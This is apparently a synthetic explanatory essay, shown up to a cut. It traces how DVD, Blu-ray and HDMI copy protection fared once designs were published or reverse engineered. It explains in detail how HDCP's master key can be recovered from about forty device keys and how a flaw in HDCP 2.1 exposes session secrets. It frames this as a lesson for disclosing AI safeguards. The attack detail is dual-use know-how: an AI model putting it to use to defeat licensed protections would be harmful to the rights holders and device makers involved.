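# Whether copy protection survives analysis once its design is published, and what this suggests for AI safeguards

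## How a content lock works and what it would mean for one to survive publication

A content lock is technology that lets licensed devices play films or music and is meant to stop people from copying them. It is also called copy protection or digital rights management (DRM). The best-known locks protect DVDs, Blu-ray discs and HDMI connections. Groups of film studios, electronics makers and computer companies designed them from the 1990s on. Some groups published their full designs, while others kept theirs secret and outsiders worked them out from the products.

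Computer security researchers have long debated whether a secret design is safer than a published one. Companies that sell AI models face a version of this question when they decide how much to disclose about their safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI developers can learn from the security community's experience with transparency, and note in passing that hidden designs are still common in DRM. Content locks are a useful comparison because the industry tried both secret and published designs on much the same problem.

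### The buyer as adversary

Encryption normally protects two people who trust each other from an eavesdropper. The sender scrambles a message with a cipher, which is a general procedure, and a key, which is a short secret number. The recipient uses the same key to reverse the procedure. The eavesdropper may know the cipher but lacks the key.

A film on a disc has no such third party. Doctorow (2004), a novelist then campaigning for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made this the centre of his case against DRM in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*. The studio sells the disc to someone who must be able to watch the film, but it also wants to stop that same person from copying it. So the buyer takes home the scrambled film and a player that contains both the cipher and the key.

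Claude Shannon observed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that the legitimate recipient differs from the enemy only in knowing which key is in use. If both have the same information, the system has no secrecy. With a content lock, the key is in the buyer's home, protected only by the casing of a chip or some tangled software. That protection may be a real obstacle, but it depends on engineering, and the mathematics of the cipher adds nothing to it.

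Time also favours the buyer. *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (2015), a paper on the website of the chip-technology company Rambus, points out that the security of existing systems is static once the players are sold. It proposes putting security code on each disc, so that a publisher can add countermeasures with every new title.

Doctorow claimed that DRM systems fail because they give users the key, not because their algorithms are flawed. This is a campaigner's generalisation, but it can be checked. If he is right, locks should fail one device at a time as people extract keys from players, and the quality of the design, published or not, should hardly matter.

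### From the studio to the screen

No single lock covers the whole route of a film. On a Blu-ray disc the first stretch belongs to the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), and the public specification, AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012), sets out the chain of keys:

1. The studio encrypts the film under a title key, and the disc stores that title key in locked form.
2. A media key unlocks the title keys. The disc does not contain the media key openly. It carries a table called the media key block, from which a player can compute it.
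3. A licensed player holds device keys, secret numbers that let it take part in the scheme. It processes the media key block with them and obtains the media key, unless the licensing body has revoked the player, that is, shut it out.

The disc also has a volume identifier, written in a way that recordable discs cannot reproduce, so a straight copy onto a blank disc lacks it. The older Content Scramble System (CSS) did the same job for DVDs. A DVD also carries the encrypted film together with its keys, which only a licensed player is supposed to be able to use.

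After the player decrypts the film, it has to send the picture to a screen, and anyone could tap an unprotected cable. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) protects the picture on the way. According to Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2003), the player checks that the screen holds a valid set of device keys, then encrypts the picture sent over the DVI or HDMI cable. It sends nothing to a device that the licensing body has revoked. *Content Supplier's Perspective*, a paper on home networks, pairs HDCP with DVI and HDMI, and a system called DTCP with FireWire. For the old analog output, Bloom, Cox and colleagues describe a separate measure in *Copy Protection for DVD Video* that prevents copying to VHS tape.

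Encryption has to end at the screen, since people cannot watch a scrambled picture. A watermark, a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, is meant to keep working after that point. A detector can find it, and it should survive copying. When the DVD group endorsed one, Sound & Vision's *Digital Watermark Technology Announced by DVD Group* reported that the mark could allow a video to be copied once, many times or never. Because a watermark does not scramble anything, it restricts only recorders designed to detect it and follow its copying limits.

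The connections between these stretches depend on contracts as much as on engineering. The HDCP specification does not cover how the player decides to release a film into the cable, while the AACS specification limits the output of protected films to a list of approved methods. Someone who wants a copy can attack whichever stretch is weakest, so even a perfect lock on the disc does not protect a film that can be copied from the cable.

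### Who designs the locks, and who reads the specification

A disc from any studio has to play in any brand of player, and the player has to work with any brand of screen, which no company can arrange alone. Computer companies were already reviewing proposals for the DVD when the film industry raised the issue of copying, and the working group expanded to include all the parties. *DVD copy protection issues* (Wehrenberg, 1999) describes how a watermarking subgroup then called for proposals and analysed entries from companies including Digimarc, Hewlett-Packard, Hitachi, IBM, NEC, Philips, Pioneer and Sony. Eight companies backed AACS: Intel, IBM, Microsoft, Panasonic, Sony, Toshiba, Disney and Warner Bros. Such coalitions became so common that, according to Manifest Technology, their organisers gave up on meaningful names and called them 3C, 4C or 6C after the number of founders.

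Each coalition sets up a licensing body, which owns the lock, issues the device keys and writes the rules for device makers. AACS LA does this for AACS, Digital Content Protection LLC for HDCP, and the DVD Copy Control Association for CSS. These bodies have power over device makers because a maker who wants keys has to sign the licence. The licence can require the maker to hide the keys well inside the product. It can also require features that have little to do with copying, such as Doctorow's example of region coding, which means a DVD bought in France won't play in an American machine.

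A jointly designed lock is hard to keep secret because every company that builds a compatible device needs the specification, the document that describes how the lock works. The HDCP specification requires devices to behave identically on the cable even where their internal designs differ, and nobody can build to that standard without the details. Even a "secret" industry specification is therefore available to engineers at many competing firms.

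A content lock has a specification, keys, and an implementation, which is the particular chip or program a maker builds to carry out the specification. Each can be public or secret, and arguments about copy protection often fail to distinguish them.

| Lock | What it guards | Specification | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | film on a DVD | secret, for licensees only | secret |
| AACS | film on a Blu-ray or HD DVD disc | public; first listed version April 2005 | secret |
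| HDCP | picture on a DVI or HDMI cable | public; first version September 1999 | secret |
| DVD watermark | the picture itself | technical details withheld at the announcement | no player key needed to carry the mark |

Implementations belong to the individual makers, and the public AACS and HDCP specifications don't disclose them. Anyone may read the specifications, but both state that building a device requires a licence.

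### Kerckhoffs's principle and what it leaves open

The Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in January 1883. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system "must not require secrecy" and that the enemy can steal it "without causing trouble" (translated in Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*).

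When Kerckhoffs wrote that a system should not require secrecy, he meant its material part: the tables, codebooks and machines. The key had to stay secret, and the correspondents had to be able to change it at will. His reason was practical. If too many people hold a system that needs secrecy, any engagement in which one of them takes part can compromise it, even without treachery. He wanted the army to accept only a method that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. A licensing body that gives its specification to a whole industry is in much the same position as his general staff.

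He also distinguished between a few people exchanging letters for a while and an army, whose commanders need one system indefinitely and cannot all change their arrangements at a given moment. He warned that an army should not count even on being able to change keys during a long campaign. The problem is harder still for players that sit in people's homes for years.

Shannon reached the same rule from mathematics. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used," a phrase now called Shannon's maxim. He considered the assumption safe because it was pessimistic. He also thought it realistic, because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

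Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, stresses that Kerckhoffs required only that security not depend on a secret design, and did not say whether the design should be published. Publishing a design does not in itself make it strong; the benefit comes from review. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, make the usual case for publication: open analysis exposes weaknesses that the designers had not thought of. According to Schneier, this takes capable people who are willing to spend years on the work, and other builders on the same side who can learn from the mistakes. Without them, a published design goes unreviewed and its flaws remain.

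Nor does the principle say that secrecy costs an attacker nothing. Hall and colleagues concede that the intuition is in a technical sense correct: if designers build the best system they can and then hide how it works, attackers first have to find that out. What the principle rules out is security through obscurity, which means *relying* on the hidden design for protection. Shannon's treatment gives an idea of why. An enemy who does not know which of three ciphers is in use can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key. If all three are equally likely, the search becomes three times as long. One more decimal digit in the key would make it ten times as long, and the owner can change a key after a leak far more easily than a design. (A wholly novel design resists this sort of counting, as Shannon admitted, but he still expected the enemy to learn it.)

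Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers rely entirely on the key for security. A further and more important gap for content locks is that this assumes the enemy does not have the key, when anyone who buys a player does. A lock can therefore satisfy the principle completely in its design and still fail in use.

### Four outcomes

"Broken" is too coarse a word for what happens to these systems. Four outcomes are worth keeping apart:

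- *No shortcut found.* Analysts with the full specification have looked for an attack better than guessing keys, and have reported none. The verdict is provisional, and it is worth as much as the effort behind it.
- *Keys extracted, design sound.* Someone reads a secret key out of a particular product. The specification is as good as it was the day before, and a better-built product might have kept its key.
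- *Damage contained by revocation.* After an extraction, the licensing body identifies the compromised device and shuts it out. With AACS this works through the media key block on new discs. Discs already sold keep their old blocks, and the stolen key still opens them.
- *Design break.* The failure follows from the specification itself and affects every product built to it, however careful the maker. Revocation is no remedy, because no device is more at fault than any other. For a watermark, the equivalent is a general way to remove the mark without spoiling the picture or sound.

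Publication matters most for the design break, because a reader could find that flaw in the specification without opening a player. The reader might be a reviewer who reports it before the product ships, or someone who finds it after the makers have sold the hardware and can no longer change it. A published specification helps less with key extraction, because the attacker learns what to look for but still has to get the key out of the device.

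All four outcomes concern the lock, but the studios cared about copying. The cipher can remain unbroken while copies of the film circulate. Doctorow argues that an ordinary person does not need to defeat the lock, only to search for a copy that someone more skilled has already extracted, so one success anywhere serves everybody. A technically worthless lock can also still prevent copying. Doctorow describes a mother of three who tried to tape her children's *Toy Story* DVD and failed because an analog protection measure called Macrovision spoiled the recording. A gadget costing about ten dollars would have defeated it, but she did not know that. Rambus accepts this kind of partial success as the realistic aim and compares piracy to credit card fraud, a risk that owners can control but never eliminate.

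## What analysts found in the public HDCP specification

The designers of HDCP, the copy protection for the connection between player and screen, published its specification from the first draft onward. In May 2001 a reader found a way to break the design without opening a device. Manufacturers built HDCP into televisions and players anyway, and in 2010 someone posted on a public website the master secret from which the licensing body computes every device key.

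### The handshake

Intel developed HDCP, and its subsidiary Digital Content Protection LLC licenses it. According to the specification's revision history, draft 0.80 came out at the Intel Developer Forum on 1 September 1999, and three more drafts went to the Copy Protection Technical Working Group on 13 October 1999, 11 November 1999 and 11 January 2000. Revision 1.0 followed on 17 February 2000.

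A player has to recognise a licensed screen that it has never met, with no help from the owner. Every licensed device therefore carries two things from the licensing body. Its *public vector* is a string of 40 bits, exactly 20 of them ones, which it reveals to any device that asks. Its *private vector* is a list of 40 secret numbers of 56 bits each. When someone plugs in the cable, the handshake runs like this:

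1. The player sends the screen its public vector and a random number, and the screen sends back its own public vector. The player checks that this vector has 20 ones and is not on the list of revoked devices.
2. Each device looks at where the ones fall in the other's public vector, takes its own secret numbers at those 20 positions and adds them up. It works modulo 2^56, which means that it throws away any part of the sum that does not fit into 56 bits.
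3. If both devices hold genuine keys, the two sums are equal. Each device derives the key for encrypting the picture from this sum, and the screen returns a 16-bit check value so that the player can confirm the match.

Step 2 computes a dot product. If *v* stands for a public vector and *u* for a private one, player A computes u_A · v_B and screen B computes u_B · v_A. Someone listening on the cable sees both public vectors but has neither private vector, so they cannot compute either dot product.

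The two sums agree, even though each device adds up different numbers, because of how the licensing body computes the private vectors. The specification does not explain the method, but the cryptographer Rolf Blom had described a very similar scheme in the early 1980s. In Blom's scheme, a trusted centre keeps a secret symmetric matrix S, a square table of numbers whose rows are the same as its columns. It gives each user a public vector *v* and a private vector *u* = S*v*. Because S is symmetric, multiplying v_A by S and then by v_B gives the same result as multiplying v_B by S and then by v_A, so any two users arrive at the same number. They need only addition and multiplication, and never have to contact the centre.

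But every private vector contains some information about S, so enough users who pool their vectors can reconstruct it. In *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2001), Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues point out that Blom saw this danger at once. He tried to maximize the number of conspirators needed for a given amount of storage per user. An HDCP private vector takes up 280 bytes, and a 40-by-40 matrix of same-sized numbers takes up 11,200 bytes, so each device holds the equivalent of one fortieth of the master secret.

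Well-tested public-key systems existed when Intel chose this scheme in 1999, but the designers told Crosby and colleagues that HDCP had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the elementary switches of a chip. This ruled out the standard methods, so the designers invented their own. Crosby and colleagues found off-the-shelf circuits for RSA, the best-known public-key system, in 18,000 gates and for a cipher called KASUMI in 3,000. Allowing 9,000 for everything else, they estimated that a secure design would need just under 30,000 gates, though they had not checked whether KASUMI was fast enough for uncompressed video. By this estimate, the insecure design used about a third as many gates as a secure one.

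### Recovering the master secret

*Apparent HDCP authentication protocol weaknesses* (Crosby, 2001), a short note dated 9 May, described the break. Crosby wrote that he was unqualified to judge the cryptography, so he looked for something else that seemed breakable and found the handshake. The website Cryptome had posted the specification only four days earlier, from a paper copy sent in by an anonymous reader. Another reader then pointed out that the original was on the licensing body's own site, according to notes on a mirrored copy of the specification (Digital Content Protection LLC, 2000).

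Revision 1.0 had been public for almost fifteen months by then, and Crosby's note is the earliest analysis that the later paper cites. The flaw was not hard to find once people looked. Keith Irwin independently discovered the same attack by July, and in August Niels Ferguson announced that he had found weaknesses but would not publish them for legal reasons.

The attack works because private vectors are a linear function of public ones. Suppose a device's public vector equals device A's plus device B's minus device C's. Then combining the private vectors of A, B and C in the same way gives a private vector that works for that device. With enough known pairs of public and private vectors, an attacker can build a working private vector for any device.

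A toy system makes this concrete. It has three positions instead of 40, two ones in each public vector instead of 20, and arithmetic modulo 11, so that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The licensing body's master secret is the matrix S with rows (2, 5, 1), (5, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 6). It issues three devices:

| Device | Public vector | Private vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | (7, 8, 5) |
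| B | (1, 0, 1) | (3, 9, 7) |
| C | (0, 1, 1) | (6, 7, 10) |

A's public vector has ones in the first two positions, so its private vector is the sum of the first two columns of S. In the handshake, A adds the first and third numbers in its private vector to get 12 (7 + 5), which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. B adds the first and second numbers in its own to get 12 (3 + 9), which leaves the same remainder, so their shared key is 1.

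An attacker who has extracted all three private vectors can recover S. A's vector is the sum of columns one and two of S, B's is the sum of columns one and three, and C's is the sum of columns two and three. Adding A's and B's vectors and subtracting C's gives (4, 10, 2), which is twice column one, so column one is (2, 5, 1). Repeating this with B's vector subtracted, and then A's, gives columns two and three, (5, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 6), and the attacker then knows everything the licensing body knows.

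Against the real system, the attack needs 40 pairs and a few seconds on a computer. None of the 40 pairs can be a combination of the others, because such a pair adds no new information. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, ran into this problem in 2006 when he explained the attack in Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*. He made up an example with four conspirators, and a reader discovered that one of the four equations followed from the other three, so the equations had no unique solution. Felten had to change one of the devices.

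Crosby and colleagues tested how often this would hinder an attacker by generating 10,000 random sets of public vectors for each of several sizes. A set of 40 was enough with probability .295, a set of 42 with probability .773, a set of 44 with probability .940 and a set of 50 with probability .999. Devices give out their public vectors freely, so an attacker can also check whether a set is enough before breaking open any devices.

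HDCP also differs from the toy system in that odd numbers can't be halved modulo 2^56, whereas any number can be halved modulo 11 by multiplying by 6. Every HDCP public vector has 20 ones, so the entries of any whole-number combination of public vectors add up to a multiple of 4. The attacker therefore can't isolate a single column of the matrix, but doesn't need to, because no device ever uses a single column. Any matrix that gives the right answers for vectors with 20 ones works as well as the original, and 40 suitable pairs are enough to determine such a matrix.

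Crosby and colleagues suggested getting the key pairs by taking apart 40 software players or 40 devices, or by buying a licence. The licence agreement offered 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 each. At that price, the 50 pairs that almost guarantee success would account for $80 of a manufacturer's order.

### Repairs that would not have worked

The licensing body had published the handshake but kept its method of generating keys secret. Crosby and colleagues proved that no such method could protect HDCP, so keeping it secret did not make the system secure.

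Their proof uses only the fact that two licensed devices always agree. When the device from before, whose public vector equals A's plus B's minus C's, performs a handshake with another device X, X adds up its own numbers according to that public vector. The result must equal the sum X would get with A, plus the one with B, minus the one with C. The new device has to match this result, and A's private vector plus B's minus C's does match it. Because this holds for every X, the attacker's combination behaves identically in every handshake to whatever private vector the licensing body issued. Any method of generating keys that makes the published handshake work is therefore equivalent to a matrix, and linear algebra will recover it.

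The licensing body could have tried to limit the damage by issuing only public vectors from a restricted family. In his first note, Crosby suggested one possible fix, which was never to use more than 39 vectors in total, but this would have been of little use for a mass-market product. If the family is larger but still restricted, an attacker can forge devices within it, although the attacker must search for new public vectors with exactly 20 ones. Crosby and colleagues thought a brute-force search would find them for a problem of this size.

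The licensing body could also sign every public vector, so that a player would accept only signed ones. This would stop an attacker from inventing new devices, but little else. Anyone listening on the cable could still see both public vectors, compute the matching private vectors, and decrypt the picture. An attacker could also copy a genuine television's signed vector into a pirate box and compute the matching private vector. Crosby and colleagues suspected that the restricted mode of DTCP, the copy protection for FireWire connections, might be a signed variant of HDCP. They couldn't tell, because DTCP's licensing body had not published the necessary details.

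The licence allowed a device to be revoked if its private key had leaked, or at the request of the US National Security Agency. Revocation works only if the licensing body can identify the offending device. Someone who holds the master secret can choose a new public vector whenever the body blocks the old one, and there are about 138 billion possible vectors, each with 20 ones in 40 positions. A pirate could also use the vector of a television in someone's home, so that the body couldn't block the pirate without blocking an honest customer. Crosby and colleagues describe a simpler attack called parroting, in which the pirate screen sends the player's own public vector back to it. The protocol doesn't require the player to notice, and the player could hardly treat its own vector as revoked. They add that parroting works only if the licensing body uses the same matrix in the same way for players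 and screens.

### Adoption after the break

Crosby and colleagues thank Intel and the licensing body, Digital Content Protection LLC, for commenting on their paper and pointing them to Blom's work. So people at those companies knew, by late 2001 at the latest, that HDCP resembled a scheme whose inventor had warned about pooled keys. Crosby and colleagues recommended abandoning HDCP for conventional cryptography. At that point HDCP was still a proposal for most of the industry, and they discussed its adoption by television makers as a possibility.

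In April 2003 Digital Content Protection LLC circulated a draft of version 1.1. It kept the 40 numbers, the 20 ones and the addition, and extended them to HDMI, the connector that was about to replace DVI on televisions. New devices with a DVI connector also had to work with the old ones. Each compatibility requirement like this made the handshake harder to replace, since a television with a different scheme would not have worked with players already sold. Three further revisions appeared between 2006 and 2009, and W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2025) lists the last as version 1.4, dated 8 July 2009.

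Felten wrote in 2006 that collecting about forty keys was "eminently doable" and only a matter of time. An anonymous reader replied below his post that the industry presumably did not care. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits devices that circumvent a lock, and the reader argued that this protection depends on whether the cable carries encryption, not on whether the encryption is strong. No document from the licensing body confirms this explanation, but it is consistent with Intel's decision to invoke the DMCA when the master key came out.

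### The master key of 2010

On 14 September 2010, news sites reported that a 40-by-40 matrix of numbers had appeared on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, with instructions for computing the keys of any player or screen. Intel confirmed two days later that the matrix was genuine, eWEEK reported. TechSpot quotes an Intel spokesperson as saying that the company could use it to generate valid device keys that worked with the protocol. Intel did not know whether an insider had leaked the master secret or an outsider had calculated it. Its spokesman Tom Waldrop told reporters that the company was investigating "how someone might have determined it", according to Silicon UK.

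The most detailed account came fourteen years later at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. In *The Master Key*, segher and Wanda (2024) said that they had derived the master key with a colleague known as Bushing. According to their slides, segher first found a key pair in a firmware update, a file that manufacturers distribute to update their devices, and then found more in other updates, "seven or eight or nine" in total. The group then considered Apple laptops but could not easily extract the keys.

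Wanda had meanwhile been studying Nvidia graphics chips for a project to write free drivers. On one generation of chips, a small protected processor decrypted the HDCP keys at start-up. Ordinary software could not read the secrets inside this processor, but it could make the processor combine them with other values and observe whether the result still passed a check. This revealed the secrets bit by bit. The key that protected the stored HDCP keys was not tied to a particular card, so anyone who could decrypt the HDCP keys on one card could do so on all of them. Bushing bought about 45 cards from an online shop and later returned them.

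With roughly fifty key pairs, the people who leaked the HDCP master key could do the linear algebra. As Crosby and colleagues had described, the matrix has no unique solution modulo 2^56. The leakers filled the undetermined parts with random numbers, partly to keep anyone from identifying the devices the keys came from. WikiLeaks declined to publish the result, and the leakers posted it on Pastebin.

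The account is probably true in outline, although it is the speakers' own claim and has no independent confirmation. 38C3's *The master key* (2024), the conference's programme entry, repeats the claim and lists segher's earlier work on the Wii and PlayStation 3 consoles, so at least one of the speakers had the skills. The details also fit. Wanda gives the size of a stored HDCP key as 285 bytes, which is exactly 40 numbers of 7 bytes plus a 5-byte public vector, and about fifty pairs is the number at which the 2001 paper predicts near-certain success. An insider would not have needed the graphics cards, but would also have had no reason to invent them fourteen years later.

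If so, both the implementations and the design failed. The firmware updates and graphics chips were badly implemented and exposed their keys, though Nvidia had already fixed the flaws in the next generation of that processor before Wanda looked at it. With a sound design, these failures would have exposed only about fifty device keys, which the licensing body could have revoked, but HDCP's design allowed them to compromise every key.

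Nvidia's processor had an undocumented instruction that held up the group's work until they found a way to identify it. They concluded that the instruction "only added obscurity, not real security". People who could do this with a closed chip could very likely have reconstructed the HDCP handshake even if Intel had kept it secret, since every device performs the handshake over an accessible cable.

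### What the key made possible

In Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, Felten explained that anyone with the master key could now compute private keys from public ones, so HDCP could not keep out eavesdroppers or prove that a device had a licence. He called HDCP a "dead letter" for security and said it had been one in theory since 2001.

The leak's practical effect was harder to determine. Waldrop told Dark Reading (*Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*) that Intel did not believe anyone could use the key in software. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier on Security, 2010) contrasted this with CSS, the DVD lock, which software alone could defeat. The danger to film studios was that an unlicensed factory might build hardware that used the key.

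A university group soon decrypted HDCP video with about 200 euros of materials. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011) reports that Intel had argued that making an HDCP chip from the master key would be highly complex and expensive. In a degree thesis project, Tim Güneysu and a final-year student, Benno Lomb, set out to measure the actual cost. They placed a commercial circuit board with a reprogrammable chip between a Blu-ray player and a screen, decrypted the stream and sent the picture to an unprotected screen.

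The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang built a product on the same kind of chip and described it in bunnie studios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*. His device, the NeTV, let viewers overlay their own text, such as a feed of Twitter messages, on protected video. It read both public vectors from the cable, used the master key to compute the shared secret, and encrypted its own pixels so that the television would accept them in place of the originals. This worked because HDCP doesn't check whether individual pixels have changed. Such a check would have required better cables, since video links make many small errors that viewers never notice.

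Huang's device never decrypted the film, so he argued that it didn't circumvent anything under the DMCA. He also argued that a useful product of this kind would make it harder for anyone to treat the master key itself as an illegal tool. Huang is an engineer, and his post doesn't report any court's opinion of these arguments. But they suggest that HDCP also served to control which devices companies could build, which has little to do with piracy. Before the leak, a company needed keys from the licensing body to build an overlay box, and the body was unlikely to approve one for fear that somebody would convert it into a copying device.

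The master key was of limited use for copying films. The Bochum researchers thought their attack would be of little interest to pirates, who had simpler methods. Boxes that removed HDCP, such as the HDfury2, existed before the leak, and people could already copy Blu-ray discs directly, as noted in an Engadget report preserved in the forum thread *HDCP 'master key' supposedly released, unlocks HDTV copy protection permanently*. Copying from the cable is also awkward because the picture there is uncompressed. At full high definition and 60 frames a second, it amounts to about 373 megabytes a second, or 2.7 terabytes for a two-hour film. A pirate would have to compress it again and lose some quality, while the film on the disc is already compressed.

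The HDCP business continued much as before. Intel said that several hundred licensees would keep using HDCP and that it would take legal action against unlicensed devices. Felten had also expected this. He thought HDCP had always been more a way to shape the consumer electronics market than a security system, and licences can shape that market whether or not the cryptography is secure.

### HDCP 2.x and the flaws in its early versions

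The licensing body, Digital Content Protection LLC, replaced the design with version 2.0 on 23 October 2008, seven years after the break and almost two years before the master key leaked. Its *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2008) uses standard components: RSA to exchange keys, AES to encrypt the picture and HMAC-SHA256 to check messages.

Each receiver now has its own RSA key pair and a certificate in which the licensing body has signed the public key and a serial number. Unlike in the signed variant of HDCP 1.x that Crosby and colleagues rejected, nobody can compute a private key from the public one or from other receivers' private keys. Someone who extracts the keys from fifty televisions gets only those fifty keys, and the licensing body can revoke each one. The body's secret signing key never goes into a device. According to Intel's *HDCP 2.3 RX Architecture*, a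 guide for chip designers, a receiver contains its private key, its certificate and a constant shared across the system.

The new protocol had flaws even though it used standard ciphers. In August 2012 the cryptographer Matthew Green downloaded the specification of version 2.1, which he had never looked at before, and analysed it as a lesson for his readers. In Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted*, he describes two flaws in the protocol. Both come from how it uses its ciphers, and neither involves breaking one.

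The serious flaw was in a feature that saves time when a player and screen reconnect. At the first handshake, the player picks a random 128-bit secret and sends it to the screen, encrypted with the screen's public key. Both sides should remember the secret for the next connection, but some screens have no safe place to store it. Such a screen encrypts the secret with an internal key and gives the result to the player to keep. To encrypt the secret, the screen generates a string of bits from the internal key and another random number that the player has supplied, then combines the string with the secret using exclusive-or (XOR). Applying XOR with the same string again restores the secret.

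The screen never checks who the player is. An attacker can therefore record the encrypted secret from a legitimate session, then pose as a player, supply the same random number as before and offer the encrypted secret as the new secret. The screen encrypts it again with the same string, which cancels the first encryption, and returns the original secret in the clear. The attacker can then decrypt a recording of the earlier session and possibly join later ones.

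The other flaw Green found was in a test of the distance between player and screen. To stop people from relaying films over the internet, the player requires the screen to answer within 7 milliseconds. A second version of the test let slow screens prepare the answer before the clock started. The devices agreed on a version through unprotected messages, so an attacker between them could tell the player that the slow version was in use and the screen that the fast one was. The screen would answer immediately, and the attacker would hold the answer until the player started its clock, so the screen could pass the test from any distance. Green thought little of this feature and treated the flaw mainly as an illustration. Alon Ziv of Discretix had found it before him.

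Green had wrongly believed that no products used version 2 yet. Martin Kaiser confirmed the serious flaw on a Samsung television and a Galaxy S II phone, and Green took his post down for three weeks so that the manufacturers could respond. In that time the licensing body, Digital Content Protection LLC, produced version 2.2; a marked-up draft of its *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012) is dated 20 August. The new version makes the string depend on random numbers from both sides, so an attacker can no longer force it to repeat. It also changes the distance test. Green judged that these changes appeared to fix both problems "at least in new devices". He based this on reading a document that was a few days old, and did not present it as a second analysis.

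The current version, 2.3, appeared in 2018 for HDMI and in 2019 for DisplayPort. Synopsys' *Why Large, High-Res Displays Need HDCP 2.3* describes its main additions as stricter hardware requirements, including a protected environment for running the code and checks for tampering. These additions defend against key extraction, the attack that remains possible even when the design is sound.

The W3C registry, updated in December 2025, still lists the revisions of HDCP 1.x alongside those of 2.x, so its maintainers think that a video service may need to refer to them. The registry does not show how many 1.x devices remain in use. The number could be large, since *HDMI-Walk* (2019), a paper about a different weakness in HDMI, estimated that there were close to 10 billion HDMI devices, with or without HDCP. Güneysu warned in 2011 that compatibility with old equipment would make the weakness in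 1.x last for years. If a player will send a film to an old screen, a box with a forged 1.x key can pose as that screen and receive the film.

### How much a reader of the specification could foresee

Working only from documents, analysts in 2001 used algebra to establish exactly how many keys an attacker needed and to show that no hidden method of generating the keys would change that number. They could not use it to estimate how long someone would take to collect the keys. According to segher and Wanda, that depended on careless firmware updates and one generation of graphics chips, neither of which a reader of the specification could have known about.

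The paper also could not determine what the licensing body would do. Crosby and colleagues showed their results to the people responsible while most televisions still lacked HDCP, but the body extended the flawed handshake to a new connector. Green published when version 2 had only just reached shops, and the body revised its specification within three weeks. The 2012 repair was much cheaper because it changed a formula and a test and left the certificates in place. A repair in 2001 would have required new keys, a new handshake and perhaps three times as many gates in every chip.

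## What reverse engineering found in secret designs such as CSS

CSS is the copy protection used on DVDs. Unlike the designers of HDCP, the companies behind CSS gave their specification only to licensees who promised to keep it secret. The design stayed secret for about three years, until source code for the cipher appeared on a public mailing list. A reader broke the cipher in two days, and three days later he could decrypt a disc without any player's key.

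### Who saw the design before 1999

In an article attached to Marks (2000), *Post-hearing Submission of Time Warner Inc*, two lawyers who took part in the negotiations, one for Time Warner and one for Matsushita, described how CSS was developed. From May 1996, film, electronics and computer companies met almost weekly. Matsushita and Toshiba offered a scheme that suited chips, but the computer companies saw that an ordinary PC would need nearly all its processing power for decryption. Several of them signed non-disclosure agreements, received the confidential description and worked out a lighter version. The group, whose stated goal was to "keep honest people honest", then agreed that this version protected films well enough against copying by consumers.

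Before CSS was released, engineers from outside the two companies examined how fast it ran, but the lawyers' article mentions no comparable study of how hard it was to break.

CSS licensing began around 31 October 1996, according to *Reply Decl. of John J. Hoy* (Hoy, 2000), a sworn statement by the president of the licensing body, the DVD Copy Control Association. Each licensee learned only the parts it needed, so a maker of descrambling chips, for example, did not learn how the scrambling worked. A company could at first show the secrets to only three employees, and a breach cost $1 million. Software players had to hide the cipher and their keys inside the program. The licence also barred licensees, the people best placed to notice a flaw, from working out how CSS operated beyond what they needed to test their own products.

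### How the cipher came out

A software player is easier to read than a chip because it is a file on the buyer's hard disk. In late summer 1998 a programmer who called himself dEZZY, from a group named Drink or Die, had the idea of taking one apart, but he had no DVD drive and had to wait. An anonymous German had the same idea in early 1999, and both had working decryption code by the middle of September. This is the groups' own account, which Kersey (1999) reprinted in *The Truth about the DVD Hack* with a warning that nobody had confirmed it. If it is right, dEZZY went from idea to working code in about a year and the German in less than nine months, and for most of the three years, CSS stayed secret because few people were trying to break it.

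The German belonged to Masters of Reverse Engineering, a group that released the Windows program DeCSS on 6 October. DeCSS copied a film to the hard disk in unscrambled form. *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, the IT Law Wiki's summary of a later court case, credits the reverse engineering to the fifteen-year-old Norwegian Jon Johansen and two others. The groups wrote in a statement, which Johansen also signed, that he had no part in breaking the cipher.

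One licensee made CSS easy to reverse engineer. According to *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch*, Johansen told a reporter that a company had not encrypted its decryption code, and the article identifies the product as the XingDVD player. Hoy confirmed by experiment that the key came from Xing. The film would not play when he blanked out Xing's key in the data that DeCSS used, but it played when he kept Xing's key and blanked out all the others.

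Bogk (2000), who knew many of the people involved, argued in *Re: DeCSS Court Hearing Report* that the secret would have come out even if Xing had been more careful. He thought Xing's carelessness had only made this happen sooner, since two groups had succeeded independently. But the *Informal DeCSS History Timeline* records that Derek Fawcus, a developer of DVD software for Linux, received an early copy of the code and found that it used the same key as Drink or Die's program, so both groups had probably opened the same badly protected player. Bogk may still be right that it was a matter of time, because other software players were on sale and all of them had to contain the cipher.

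On 25 October someone anonymously posted source code for the CSS cipher to LiViD, a mailing list for people who wanted to play DVDs on Linux. People could already run DeCSS, but the source code let them read how CSS worked.

### Player keys, disc keys and title keys

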